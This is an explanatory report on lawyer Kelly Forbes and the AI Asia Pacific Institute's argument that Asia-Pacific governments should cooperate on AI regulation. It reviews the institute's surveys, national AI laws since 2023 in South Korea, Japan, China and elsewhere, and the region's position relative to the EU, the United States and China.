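# Kelly Forbes on regional cooperation in AI regulation across the Asia-Pacific

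## Who Kelly Forbes is and where the case for cooperation is recorded

Kelly Forbes is a lawyer who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, guidelines and institutions through which governments and companies control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Forbes is president and executive director of the AI Asia Pacific Institute, a non-profit that publishes surveys of AI rules in the Asia-Pacific region. Forbes and the institute hold that governments there should work together to write AI rules that suit the region. Those governments' AI policies are at very different stages. When the institute surveyed thirteen countries in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2023), China already had binding rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), while Brunei had yet to announce a national AI strategy.

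### Career and commercial ties

Informa's *Kelly Forbes*, a speaker biography for the Asia Tech x Singapore conference, lists qualifications in both common law, the English tradition in which judges' past decisions bind later courts, and civil law, the continental European tradition based on written codes. Both traditions are found in the Asia-Pacific, with common law in Australia and Singapore and civil law in Japan and Indonesia. Champions Speakers' *Kelly Forbes*, a booking agency's promotional profile, lists degrees including a Bachelor of Laws from UNICURITIBA, a university in Brazil (presumably the source of the civil-law qualification), and a Graduate Diploma in Legal Practice from the Australian National University.

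Forbes's early posts were in international law. According to the agency's list, Forbes served in 2013 as secretary and president of the Victorian chapter of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers and scholars, and in 2015 became a founding member of its Singapore branch. Development Asia, a website of the Asian Development Bank, also mentions leadership roles in the association. The first AI posts on the list date from 2020, when Forbes became director of the institute, a guest lecturer at Bond University in Australia and a member of the founding review board of *AI and Ethics*, a Springer Nature journal. Forbes therefore came to AI from a field whose long-standing problem is how states with different legal systems can agree when none can compel the others. None of the biographies mentions work as an AI engineer or in an agency that regulates AI.

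Forbes took on two advisory roles in 2024. One is on a committee of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial free zone with its own commercial law, where Forbes works on how autonomous and semi-autonomous systems process personal data. Dubai is outside the region the institute surveys.

The other role is commercial, and it matters more for how a reader weighs Forbes's views. Qlik is a software company that sells data analytics and integration tools to more than 40,000 customers. Qlik (2024) named Forbes in January of that year to a new AI Council, which was to guide the company's research and development and inform its plans for future products. In January 2026 Qlik still listed Forbes as a member. Neither announcement gives the terms of the appointment, including any pay.

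A software firm that sells in many countries usually saves money when those countries' rules fit together, so Qlik, which Forbes advises, stands to gain from the policy Forbes recommends. But strict national rules that differ from one another also create demand for products like Qlik's "AI Sovereignty Initiative", which helps customers control where their data is stored. There is no sign that Qlik shaped Forbes's position on regional rules, and the institute was promoting regional dialogue about three years before Qlik's council existed. The tie is clearest in Forbes's advice to companies. In *Harnessing Global Perspectives for AI Industry Leadership*, an article on Qlik's website, Forbes held up Qlik's council as a benchmark for other companies.

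The AI Asia Pacific Institute dates from 2019, according to FutureCIO's *Rule of law much needed for AI use to thrive* (2026), an interview with Forbes in a technology trade publication. Qlik's profile page, *Kelly Forbes*, calls Forbes a co-founder. The institute has described its purpose differently over the years. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of its website that invited visitors to take part in a 2021 survey, gives the aim as to connect the region and "facilitate dialogue on AI". By 2023 the aim was to address AI's social, legal and ethical risks through international cooperation. In Forbes's recent biographies it is to strengthen Asia-Pacific economies through the responsible development and adoption of AI. The emphasis has moved from risk towards growth, but working across borders was part of the purpose from early on. The surveys should therefore be read with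 some caution, because an organisation set up to promote cooperation was always likely to recommend it.

Forbes runs the institute with Peter Brimble, whom Tech Policy Press' *Peter Brimble* describes as its board chair and vice president. Brimble has a background in development policy and also speaks for the institute in public. In August 2025 he presented a study by the institute and LinkedIn, the professional networking company, on jobs in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Free Malaysia Today's *Over half of Asean jobs will be affected by AI* (2025) reports the study's headline estimate that AI will significantly affect between 54% and 59% of jobs there.

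### The case, and four terms it needs

In the article for Qlik's website, Forbes argues that without ethical guidelines that everyone accepts, countries approach AI in fragmented ways, which can hinder cooperation and open regulatory loopholes. In its 2023 survey, the AI Asia Pacific Institute says that governments and regulators in the Asia-Pacific must work together on their frameworks, and that the region will probably write its own history of AI governance, separate from the European Union's. In 2026 Forbes told FutureCIO that Southeast Asian governments want AI that reflects the region's values, and that they see cooperation as a way to be stronger collectively.

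"Working together" can mean different things in law, and four terms help distinguish them. **Hard law** consists of binding rules that a state can enforce, for instance with fines. **Soft law** consists of guidelines, principles and voluntary codes that carry no legal penalty. **Harmonisation** means making different countries' rules the same or nearly the same. **Interoperability** means keeping different national rules but making them work together, for example by having each country accept the same test results.

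"Hard" and "soft" describe how binding a rule is, while harmonisation and interoperability describe how two countries' rules relate. Either hard or soft law can therefore be harmonised or interoperable. For example, ten governments that adopted the same voluntary code word for word would have harmonised soft law. If two governments with different statutes agreed to recognise each other's safety tests, their hard law would be interoperable.

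Harmonisation means that countries have identical rules. For example, a firm might sell CV-screening software, which ranks job applications, to employers in two countries. Under harmonised rules, both countries would require the same test of whether the software ranks equally qualified men and women alike, set the same pass mark and make employers give applicants the same notice. The firm would build one product, pay for one test and file the same papers in both countries.

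Now suppose the rules differ. Country A requires employers to tell applicants that software ranks them. Country B doesn't, but it requires a person to review every rejection. Both countries require a test for bias, and both regulators accept a report from the same laboratory in A. Under this arrangement, called interoperability, the firm has to set up the product differently in each country but pays for only one test. Interoperability is easier for the two legislatures, since neither has to change its rules on notices or reviews, but harder for the regulators. B's regulator has to trust a laboratory in another country, and the report has to cover the kinds of bias that B's law prohibits. If B also forbids age discrimination and the laboratory didn't test for it, the report gives B's regulator only part of the evidence it needs.

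Forbes and the institute use more than one of these meanings. In the 2023 survey, the institute calls international harmonisation necessary but also expects the region to take its own approach. In the signed article, Forbes asks for "a comprehensive, universally accepted set of ethical guidelines", which would be harmonised soft law on a world scale. Neither Forbes nor the institute proposes a single AI statute for the Asia-Pacific in these two texts.

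### Who said what, and where

The case for cooperation is recorded in few sources, and most of them are the institute's. It is safest to credit a view to Forbes only where Forbes signed it or an interviewer reports Forbes stating it. Positions in institute publications belong to the institute, and podcast guests' views belong to the guests. Forbes leads the institute and probably agrees with most of what it publishes, but this is an inference, and it is weaker for more specific claims.

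The three annual surveys, for 2021, 2022 and 2023, are the largest part of the record. All concern what the institute calls trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. The 2022 edition concentrated on Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. It assessed each country's best practices, opportunities, challenges and prospects for collaboration, with the stated aim of finding common ground for regional and international work. The 2023 edition covered more countries more briefly, adding several in Southeast Asia and leaving out India.

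The 2023 acknowledgements credit two interns, Joseph Negrine and Ruby Liptak, with the research and preparation. They also thank Wendy Bonython, a law professor at Bond University, for help with the editing, and the institute's advisory board for its insights, but they do not mention Forbes. The survey is therefore good evidence of what the institute was prepared to publish in 2023, but not of how Forbes would have put any given point.

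Some writing from the institute's circle is by named authors other than Forbes. In *Bridging the divide*, Hua and Brimble call for technical and governance support so that the Pacific Islands can use AI in ways that reflect local needs and values. Their argument is close enough to Forbes's that a careless reader could easily confuse the two.

The risk of mistaking other people's opinions for Forbes's is greater with the AI Asia Pacific Institute Podcast, which has 52 episodes. In a series that accompanied the 2022 survey, Seongwook Heo, a law professor at Seoul National University and a former judge, discussed South Korea, and Wan Sie Lee discussed Singapore. The fifth season covered the regulation of ChatGPT, with Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh, Pedro Domingos and Luciano Floridi as guests. The institute said it hoped to draw concrete recommendations for regulators from these conversations.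 The choice of guests and topics shows only what the institute thought worth asking about.

Conference talks are more directly attributable to Forbes. Development Asia lists a set of slides by Forbes, "The Responsible Use and Development of AI in Asean", dated 24 September 2024. On 8 October 2025, Forbes gave a talk on generative AI in ASEAN at a Singapore trade fair. According to the organisers' summary, Tech Week Singapore's *Driving the Responsible Development and Use of Generative AI in ASEAN* (2025), the talk would cover how the private sector can lead in responsible adoption, drawing on the institute's publications. The summary mentions collaboration between companies, but not governments aligning their laws. These titles and summaries are reliable evidence of what Forbes chose to speak about and when, but they contain little of the reasoning, and an organiser may well have written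 the summary.

Signed articles are the best evidence of what Forbes thinks, but only one is traceable, a three-minute read published by Qlik, a company that Forbes advises. Tech Policy Press' *Kelly Forbes*, a contributor page at an outlet that covers technology policy, has a short biography but no titles or dates of articles. The Qlik article is undated, but its references to the AI safety summit in South Korea and to Qlik's conference in Orlando place it around the middle of 2024. It is mostly about global forums. Forbes does make part of the regional case, writing that countries without a "seat at the table" suffer most from fragmentation and that governance needs more voices from underrepresented regions. The article contains no plan for how Asia-Pacific governments should cooperate with one another.

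Press interviews fill some of the gap, though their settings vary. SiliconANGLE's *Qlik AI Council sets the bar for ethical, human-centered AI* (2025) comes from Qlik's own conference, where the outlet's video arm was a paid media partner. SiliconANGLE disclosed this and said Qlik had no editorial control. Forbes said in the interview that Qlik had "managed to bring so much diversity into the same room". The interview fairly records Forbes's support for the council but has no bearing on regional rules.

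The FutureCIO interview of 8 May 2026 is much more useful because Forbes talks about ASEAN directly, but the reporter quotes few of Forbes's words on cooperation. Forbes is quoted as saying that ASEAN has "really woken up" over the past year. The reporter then paraphrases Forbes as saying that member states recognise a need to build regionally and cooperate more, which describes what those governments have concluded. Forbes plainly approves, but readers have to infer that from the rest of the interview.

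## What the institute's surveys of national AI rules found

The case for governments to work together on AI rules depends partly on how much those rules differ. The institute's broadest evidence on this is its 2023 survey, which gives a page or two to each of thirteen countries: Australia, Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. The survey is a useful record of what governments had written down by mid-2023, but it is much weaker on how those rules worked in practice, and new laws have made several of its entries out of date.

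### How the institute worked

The AI Asia Pacific Institute doesn't explain its method in the 2023 edition, but the endnotes suggest a desk review of published laws, strategies and guidelines. Some sources are first-hand, such as the Australian government's discussion paper on safe AI, but the institute read China's regulations in unofficial English translations and took its account of New Zealand's Algorithm Charter from a post on the website NewZealand.AI. It warns readers that the information may be incomplete.

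The country entries don't follow a common set of questions. Brunei's entry describes a training scheme called Teens in AI, while Australia's describes the privacy regulator's action against Clearview AI, which had collected people's photos from social media without permission. If an entry leaves out a subject, a reader can't tell whether the country has no rule on it or the researchers didn't look for one.

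The institute borrows a distinction from Hiroki Habuka, a specialist in Japanese AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Some approaches are "holistic and hard-law based", covering AI as a whole, while others are "sector-specific and soft-law based", covering particular industries. The institute says that most of the thirteen countries relied on guidelines, principles and self-regulation, and that few had shown a willingness to pass hard law, but it does not sort the countries into Habuka's two groups.

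The institute reviewed documents, which can show what governments have promised or required but not whether regulators enforce the rules. The Clearview case is one of the few examples of enforcement in the survey. The institute also doesn't estimate how much more a company spends to meet two countries' rules instead of one. This is a serious gap, because the cost of differences between countries is central to any argument that fragmentation does harm.

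The three editions also can't be read as a time series, because the AI Asia Pacific Institute invited responses to a questionnaire for the first edition, then changed the countries and the level of detail between the second and third. Differences between editions may therefore reflect changes in method more than changes in law.

### The findings of 2023

China had gone furthest with binding rules, writing them one technology at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, forbade models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning realistic artificial images, sound and video, followed in January 2023 and banned using the technology for disinformation. From August 2023, providers of generative AI had to ensure that their systems reflected China's core values and that their training data respected intellectual property. The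 August rules covered only services open to the public in China, so systems built for use overseas were exempt.

Japan's economy ministry had concluded in 2021 that binding requirements for all AI systems were "deemed unnecessary at the moment". It doubted that regulation would control the risks and feared that it would hold back innovation. Japan did have binding rules for particular industries, including a requirement that firms using high-speed trading algorithms manage their risks. Its unusually permissive copyright rules let developers train AI on copyrighted works without permission as long as the purpose was not to enjoy the ideas or emotions expressed in them, though developers might need permission if training unreasonably harmed the copyright holder. Because these rules conflicted with China's, a developer that trained a model lawfully in Japan could have had trouble offering it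 to the public in China, whether or not either country had a general AI law.

A South Korean parliamentary committee had approved an AI bill in February 2023. The bill combined support for the industry with ethical principles and encouraged companies to set up voluntary ethics committees. Australia had eight voluntary principles from 2019 and otherwise relied on existing law, such as its Privacy Act and its rules for medical products. The Australian government said it wanted harmonisation because Australia is a small, open economy that depends on AI systems supplied from abroad. This supports the institute's case better than most of the survey does, since it is a government's account of its own interest.

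Singapore preferred voluntary tools. Its data protection regulator had published a governance framework for companies. In June 2023, its Infocomm Media Development Authority released AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own systems against recognised principles. The central bank had also published five papers on how banks could check their AI for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency.

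The other seven Southeast Asian countries in the survey had strategies, drafts and proposals, but none had a general AI law in force:

- Thailand had gone furthest with a draft. Its proposed decree of October 2022 set stricter rules for riskier systems and banned some outright, and the government wanted enforceable AI laws by the end of 2027.
- A bill in the Philippines would have created an AI Development Authority to write regulations and handle complaints.
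- Vietnam had draft technical standards and a new decree on personal data.
- Malaysia had a roadmap and a framework for responsible AI, both voluntary.
- Indonesia's 2020 strategy had recommended a data ethics board, which the government had not set up.
- Cambodia's first report on its AI industry had come out only that May, and Brunei had no AI strategy at all.

The survey does not cover Laos or Myanmar, which also belong to ASEAN. Both are among the region's poorer countries, so leaving them out probably makes Southeast Asia look somewhat better prepared than it was.

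The institute illustrates the gap in preparedness with the 2022 Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Singapore, South Korea and Australia were in the top ten, while Cambodia ranked 132nd of 181 countries. The index measures how ready a government is to use AI in public services, not to regulate it, and Australia and Singapore scored very well with mostly voluntary rules. The ranking does suggest that some governments have far fewer specialists and systems to draw on, and those governments would find it hardest to check a foreign laboratory's test report.

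### India and the 2022 edition

The 2023 survey left out India, which matters because India has more people than any other country in the region. The 2022 edition had included India in the search for common ground. In August 2022, episode 41 of the AI Asia Pacific Institute's podcast, *The AI Landscape & Governance in Australia and India*, covered both countries, followed by an episode on India alone, *Arunima Sarkar on the AI Landscape & Governance in India*.

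The pairing made sense because neither country had a general AI law at the time. India's government think tank, NITI Aayog (2021), had published a roadmap for responsible AI after 15 months of work that included public consultation. NITI Aayog wanted to encourage adoption and build public trust under the slogan "AI for All", and Australia's voluntary principles had much the same purpose. But governments can easily agree on principles that bind nobody, so this similarity is little evidence that they would accept each other's tests or enforce each other's rules.

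The podcast guests were not always independent observers, either. The guest in episode 43, *Wan Sie LEE on the AI Landscape & Governance in Singapore* (AI Asia Pacific Institute, 2022), was an official of IMDA, the agency behind AI Verify. Lee also co-wrote *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* (Yeong, Lee and Tan, 2023) with two other Singaporean officials. An official can explain very well what the government intends but is not the right person to ask whether its approach works.

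### The law since 2023

| Country | Position in the institute's survey | Main instruments since, to February 2026 (South Korea: November 2026) | Penalties for companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI | Labelling rules for AI-generated content (September 2025); AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Yes |
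| South Korea | A bill in parliament that favoured self-regulation | AI Basic Act (January 2026), since amended | Fines of up to 30 million won, generally deferred |
| Japan | Voluntary principles, no general AI law | AI Promotion Act (2025); first Basic Plan (December 2025) | None under the act |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and a testing toolkit | Voluntary frameworks for generative AI (2024) and AI agents (2026); ban on deepfakes of election candidates (2024) | Under the election law |
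| Australia | Voluntary principles and existing law | National AI Plan (December 2025) | Under existing law |
| India | Not in the 2023 survey | Voluntary governance guidelines (November 2025); labelling rules for synthetic media (February 2026) | Platforms risk losing legal immunity |

South Korea's law has changed the most. The bill in the institute's survey lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in May 2024, and the next National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that December. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, explains the duties that began on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative or "high-impact" AI. High-impact systems are those that can seriously affect people in fields named in the law, such as hiring and lending. Operators of these systems must also plan for risks,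 provide human oversight and keep records.

Separate safety duties apply to very large models. The criteria include training that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall into both groups and be subject to both sets of duties.

This is hard law, but the penalties are small. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $21,000, for offences such as failing to notify users. One test of whether a foreign company must appoint a representative in the country is annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won. For a company with that revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue. The science ministry is also delaying most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as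 a death.

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, had argued from the draft of the act's enforcement decree that the government had made the law largely symbolic by delaying fines and keeping its scope narrow. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min wrote that real oversight would have to come from the country's privacy law. Min is right about the fines, but "no bite" goes too far. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, as Cooley notes, and losing the Korean market for a month would cost most companies far more than a $21,000 fine.

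It is also unclear whom the act covers. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, ZDNet Korea). The act applies to businesses that "provide" AI, so the bank could argue that it provides loans, merely uses AI internally, and needn't tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who don't know that AI assessed them can't challenge the result. Kang didn't claim that the bank's reading was correct, but said the law should rule it out. This uncertainty also affects cooperation, because another country's regulator can hardly judge whether Korean rules are equivalent to its own while Korean lawyers disagree about whom those rules bind.

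The rules are still changing. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August. Some would tighten it, for example by letting the state designate and manage models that endanger national security, while others would loosen it, such as one exempting simple photo edits from the labelling duty.

The amendments that have passed mostly promote the industry. According to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), one has been in force since July. It has public bodies consider AI products first when they buy, and adds support for people who struggle to use AI. In October, 이 (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* on another amendment, which makes training data from government projects available through a shared hub.

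On 6 November the government's AI strategy committee adopted a general policy on AI legislation. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that ministries are to amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties before adding to them. By then, members of parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's full four years.

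Japan also passed a general AI law, but one that keeps the light touch the institute described in 2023. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted that December. Companies must cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but the act contains no fines.

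In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, but its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 set them aside and relied on existing law. Eight days later, Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law with duties that depend on a system's risk. The institute had reasoned in 2023 that governments usually promote AI before they regulate it comprehensively, so developed countries might regulate first. South Korea fits that expectation, but Vietnam and Australia do not.

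### Closer together or further apart

AI rules in South Korea, Japan and Australia have moved apart since 2023. In that year, a company that offered a chatbot in Seoul, Tokyo and Sydney faced no general AI statute in any of the three. By 2026 it had statutory duties in Seoul, a duty to cooperate in Tokyo with no penalty for failing to do so, and only existing law to follow in Sydney. South Korea, Vietnam and India, however, have all moved some way towards China, which in 2023 was the only surveyed country with binding rules written specifically for generative AI.

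The rules have converged more in what they cover. China, South Korea and India all now require labels on some AI-generated content. China requires both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. South Korea lets companies choose how to notify users inside a chatbot or game, but expects clearer labels on realistic images, sound and video that users can download and share, according to the International Trade Administration. One of the bills 안 describes would require developers to add machine-readable labels and service companies to add visible ones, which would bring Korean practice closer to China's. Labelling therefore looks like a more promising subject for a shared technical standard than high-impact AI, which South Korea is still struggling to define. On balance, the regimes have probably moved further apart in legal force since 2023, even though they have come to address the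 same concerns.

The division between hard and soft law no longer describes these countries' AI rules well, and it fit them only loosely in 2023. Habuka's two labels each describe both how broad the rules are and whether they are binding. China's rules matched neither label because they were hard but covered one technology at a time. Japan's act is now holistic but soft, the reverse of China's combination. In South Korea, enforcement also matters, because a binding duty that is not enforced with fines may change companies' behaviour less than a voluntary test that large customers insist on.

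Privacy law is the one kind of hard law that many of the surveyed countries share. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand were already applying theirs to AI, South Korea was strengthening its rules, Vietnam's decree had just come into force and Brunei was drafting a law. But the rules differ in ways that matter to AI developers. European privacy law lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh. Vietnam's 2023 decree did not recognise that ground, so a company that relied on it elsewhere needed another legal basis in Vietnam.

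## How Forbes places the region in relation to the EU, the United States and China

The institute's surveys mostly compare Asia-Pacific countries with one another, but in 2026 Forbes focused more on where Southeast Asia stands between the United States and China. Forbes also said the region should cooperate because the powers it used to follow have become unreliable, a reason that hardly appears in the 2023 survey.

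### The argument of the May 2026 interview

Forbes told FutureCIO that the major powers usually work through the problems of a new technology as its market develops, while other regions watch and consider what the outcome means for them. With AI, the powers to watch are the United States and China. Forbes said the US-Iran war and other tensions had made it unclear how countries should adopt AI safely, and that ASEAN governments had noticed this uncertainty. According to Forbes, these governments traditionally relied on the West, but over the past year they have worked on their independence, and they don't want a "copy-and-paste" version of Silicon Valley.

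A US order a month later supported the point about unpredictable powers. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to restrict two of its most advanced models to US nationals, then later lifted the order. While it applied, a hospital in Manila that relied on one of those models would have had to stop using it, however well Philippine AI rules fitted with Thailand's. The unreliability of these powers is therefore a stronger reason to have a second supplier than to coordinate AI law. Shared rules would help mainly by making it easier to switch suppliers.

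Forbes also said that responsible AI requires laws that stand above political interests. If a ministry can waive a ban on biased lending software whenever a favoured bank objects, for example, neither customers nor foreign regulators can rely on the ban. Forbes didn't say which governments meet this condition. Read strictly, it would exclude China and Vietnam, where the courts answer to a ruling Communist Party, although both are among the countries that have gone furthest in writing binding AI rules.

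Forbes said that some technology vendors may already have more power than governments, and that companies lobby over the design of laws. Forbes wants governments to understand AI better so that they can regulate it without holding back innovation. The interview includes no example of a specific company or law, so it is weak evidence of how far power has shifted. Azeez (2026), in *Southeast Asia's costly AI bargain with US tech giants*, raises the related concern that US firms' AI investments in the region may reproduce its existing dependence on foreign technology. Regional cooperation could strengthen governments' position, since a company can more easily threaten to leave one small market than all eleven ASEAN members at once, though Forbes doesn't make this argument in the interview.

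The interview shows what Forbes thinks governments want, but it isn't evidence that they agree. Some ministers have said similar things. Marketing-Interactive reports that at a 2026 summit in Jakarta, Singapore's Josephine Teo and Indonesia's Meutya Hafid called for harmonised regulations and pragmatic technology choices. But they did not equate sovereignty with self-sufficiency, and they spoke for only two governments.

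The change may also be older than Forbes suggests. The Bennett School (2026), a policy school at Cambridge, studied 327 official documents from ASEAN, APEC and two other international bodies, and found that these bodies were already rejecting a choice between two camps. The documents date from 2015 to 2024, before the year in which Forbes says ASEAN changed.

### SEA-LION, computing power and electricity

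Forbes's example of AI that reflects the region's values is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a Singapore-led family of large language models. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in a vast body of text, so they tend to work best in languages that are well represented in that text, above all English. SEA-LION's developers add text in languages such as Thai, Indonesian and Vietnamese so that the models handle local usage and cultural context better.

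SEA-LION is only partly independent of foreign technology, because AI Singapore, the national programme behind it, made several of the later versions by further training open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. No foreign government can easily switch off a version that someone in the region has already downloaded, but the developers still benefit when American and Chinese companies release new base models. SEA-LION's success would also be little evidence of whether governments can regulate together, since they can share a language model without aligning their rules.

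Forbes ties independence to computing power because models need specialised chips, which run in data centres that need steady electricity. A country that rents all its computing abroad could lose it in a dispute. Forbes said that some ASEAN markets lack data centres and reliable power grids. In the same article, Tanya Ahuja of Equinix, a data-centre operator, said power has become so scarce that the company now looks for electricity before land, instead of after. Wong and colleagues add that coal and gas supply roughly 70% of the power in the six largest ASEAN data-centre markets, and that Indonesia had blackouts in mid-2026, partly because of events in the Middle East.

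A country that hosts a data centre can still depend on foreign companies. Wong and colleagues describe a 360-megawatt campus on the Indonesian island of Batam that is due to run 170,000 Nvidia chips from early 2027. An Australian firm will operate it and a Singapore-based firm is helping to develop it, while Indonesia supplies the land and power. If the US government restricted sales of Nvidia chips, owning the land would not help Indonesia replace them.

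GovInsider's *Sovereignty in the age of AI* suggests that small economies aim for the more modest goal of keeping the ability to change providers. This fits the case for regional cooperation, because governments can switch more easily if suppliers' systems work together and meet similar rules. A push for ownership could make that cooperation harder. Orlowski argues in *The Sovereignty Trap* that vague ideas of "sovereign AI" can weaken cooperation and interoperability in Southeast Asia.

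ASEAN members also compete for data centres. Modern Diplomacy's *The ASEAN AI Dilemma* (2026) describes Malaysia competing on fiscal terms, Indonesia putting sovereignty first and Thailand relying on diplomacy. Each strategy makes sense for the country that chose it, but the article argues that together they are drawing ASEAN into internal rivalry. Forbes presents infrastructure as a reason for the region to cooperate, but it is at least as likely to divide governments, since a data centre built in Malaysia is often one that Indonesia or Thailand has lost.

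### Europe as a model

In the interview Forbes names the United States and China as the major powers in AI and doesn't mention the European Union. Three years earlier, the EU had been the AI Asia Pacific Institute's main point of comparison. In its 2023 survey, the institute called the EU a "trailblazer" for proposing the AI Act, a binding law that sets duties according to how risky a system's use is. But it expected the Asia-Pacific to develop its own approach, citing the region's large, fast-growing economies and their role as both developers and users of AI.

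The survey describes a good deal of borrowing from Europe. Thailand's draft decree appeared to take its risk-based approach partly from the EU's proposal, and Vietnam's decree on personal data resembled European privacy law. The institute's definition of trustworthy AI also matches the one in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. But according to Wang (2024), in *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation*, ASEAN's AI guide diverged from EU rules by emphasising innovation and cultural sensitivity. Wang wrote this two years before the EU delayed any of the duties in those rules, so the delay can't explain the divergence.

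The delay concerns the most demanding part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality, risk assessment and transparency. Most of these duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later, less than a week before that date.

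Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the new deadlines: 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, such as medical devices. The delay was partly because companies first needed technical standards and guidance. For example, a company required by law to use good training data needs to know which tests would satisfy a regulator.

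Countries in the region can still copy the Act, and its basic approach has changed little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. But the delay means the region cannot yet see how the high-risk duties work in practice. If Thailand wanted to watch European regulators apply them before finishing its own law, it would have to wait until at least the end of 2027. The nearest working example is now South Korea, whose duties for high-impact AI began more than 22 months before the EU's new date for standalone systems, though with most fines deferred.

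This strengthens the case for Asia-Pacific governments to learn from one another more than the case for writing different rules from Europe's. The EU has shared institutions and many specialists, and its standards still weren't ready in time. ASEAN governments with fewer specialists would probably find the work harder, and they may do better to wait for the European standards and adapt them.

Europe also remains a working model for labelling AI-generated content. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that such content must carry a machine-readable mark. The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December. Governments in the region can study both this duty and China's rule on hidden labels, which are binding versions of much the same idea.

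The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN firms can't afford to ignore EU's AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act applies to exporters of goods such as smart electronics, car parts and diagnostic tools. It cites fines of up to 7% of global turnover, although that maximum is for prohibited uses of AI and the ceiling for breaching high-risk duties is lower. A Thai manufacturer that sells to Europe will have to meet the European rules whatever ASEAN adopts, and will pay for compliance twice if the regional rules are different.

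### The United States: few federal duties, but control over access

The United States has no general federal law on AI. *Beyond the Matrix*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a decentralised system based on executive orders that emphasises innovation and competition. Ye and Daniels, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, call the AI Action Plan that President Trump launched in July 2025 "competitive" and "deregulatory". The federal government relies largely on companies to cooperate voluntarily on the safety of the most advanced models.

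Some US states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027. Few companies in Southeast Asia build models on that scale, so these laws are of limited use there as a template, but a regulator in Jakarta can still learn from the frameworks published under California's law.

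The US government's approach to AI safety is much more voluntary than its approach to access. The June order on Anthropic's models was legally binding and directly affected foreign users. A Southeast Asian country could therefore agree entirely with the light federal approach to safety and still have good reason to fear depending on American AI. This supports Forbes's view that the United States is unpredictable, but it has little to do with whether American safety rules are a good model.

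### China as a supplier and as part of the region

Forbes wants ASEAN to depend less on China, among other powers, and China is also one of the thirteen countries in the institute's 2023 survey of the region. Besides the article for Qlik, Forbes has signed one on ASEAN's relationship with China. In *ASEAN must strike a balanced AI relationship with China*, Forbes and Maughan (2026) say that China's AI infrastructure, open-source models and digital services offer ASEAN large economic gains, but they also see risks of technological dependence, lost sovereignty and friction with the United States. They recommend hedging, which means dealing with rival suppliers so that none becomes indispensable. They want ASEAN to buy infrastructure from several sources, invest in its own AI, and use its data and its appeal as a site for infrastructure to get better terms from China.

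Hedging may become harder. The United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in December 2025, and China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Wong and colleagues note that Singapore and the Philippines were the only ASEAN members to have joined Pax Silica by September 2026. They also cite a draft US letter, seen by Reuters, that warns partners against trying to belong to everything. They still think ASEAN can draw on both sides. Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption* argues that hedging works best when several states align, as Southeast Asian countries did during the Cold War. If that is right, Forbes and Maughan's advice depends on regional unity, which competition for data centres is weakening.

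Neither the interview nor the abstract of the article with Maughan addresses whether ASEAN should coordinate its AI rules with China. The abstract presents China as a supplier and a negotiating counterpart. The institute was more positive about China in 2023, when it described the country as a leader in AI regulation and suggested that collaborations like a Malaysian-Chinese research programme could improve understanding of AI's risks and strengthen national governance.

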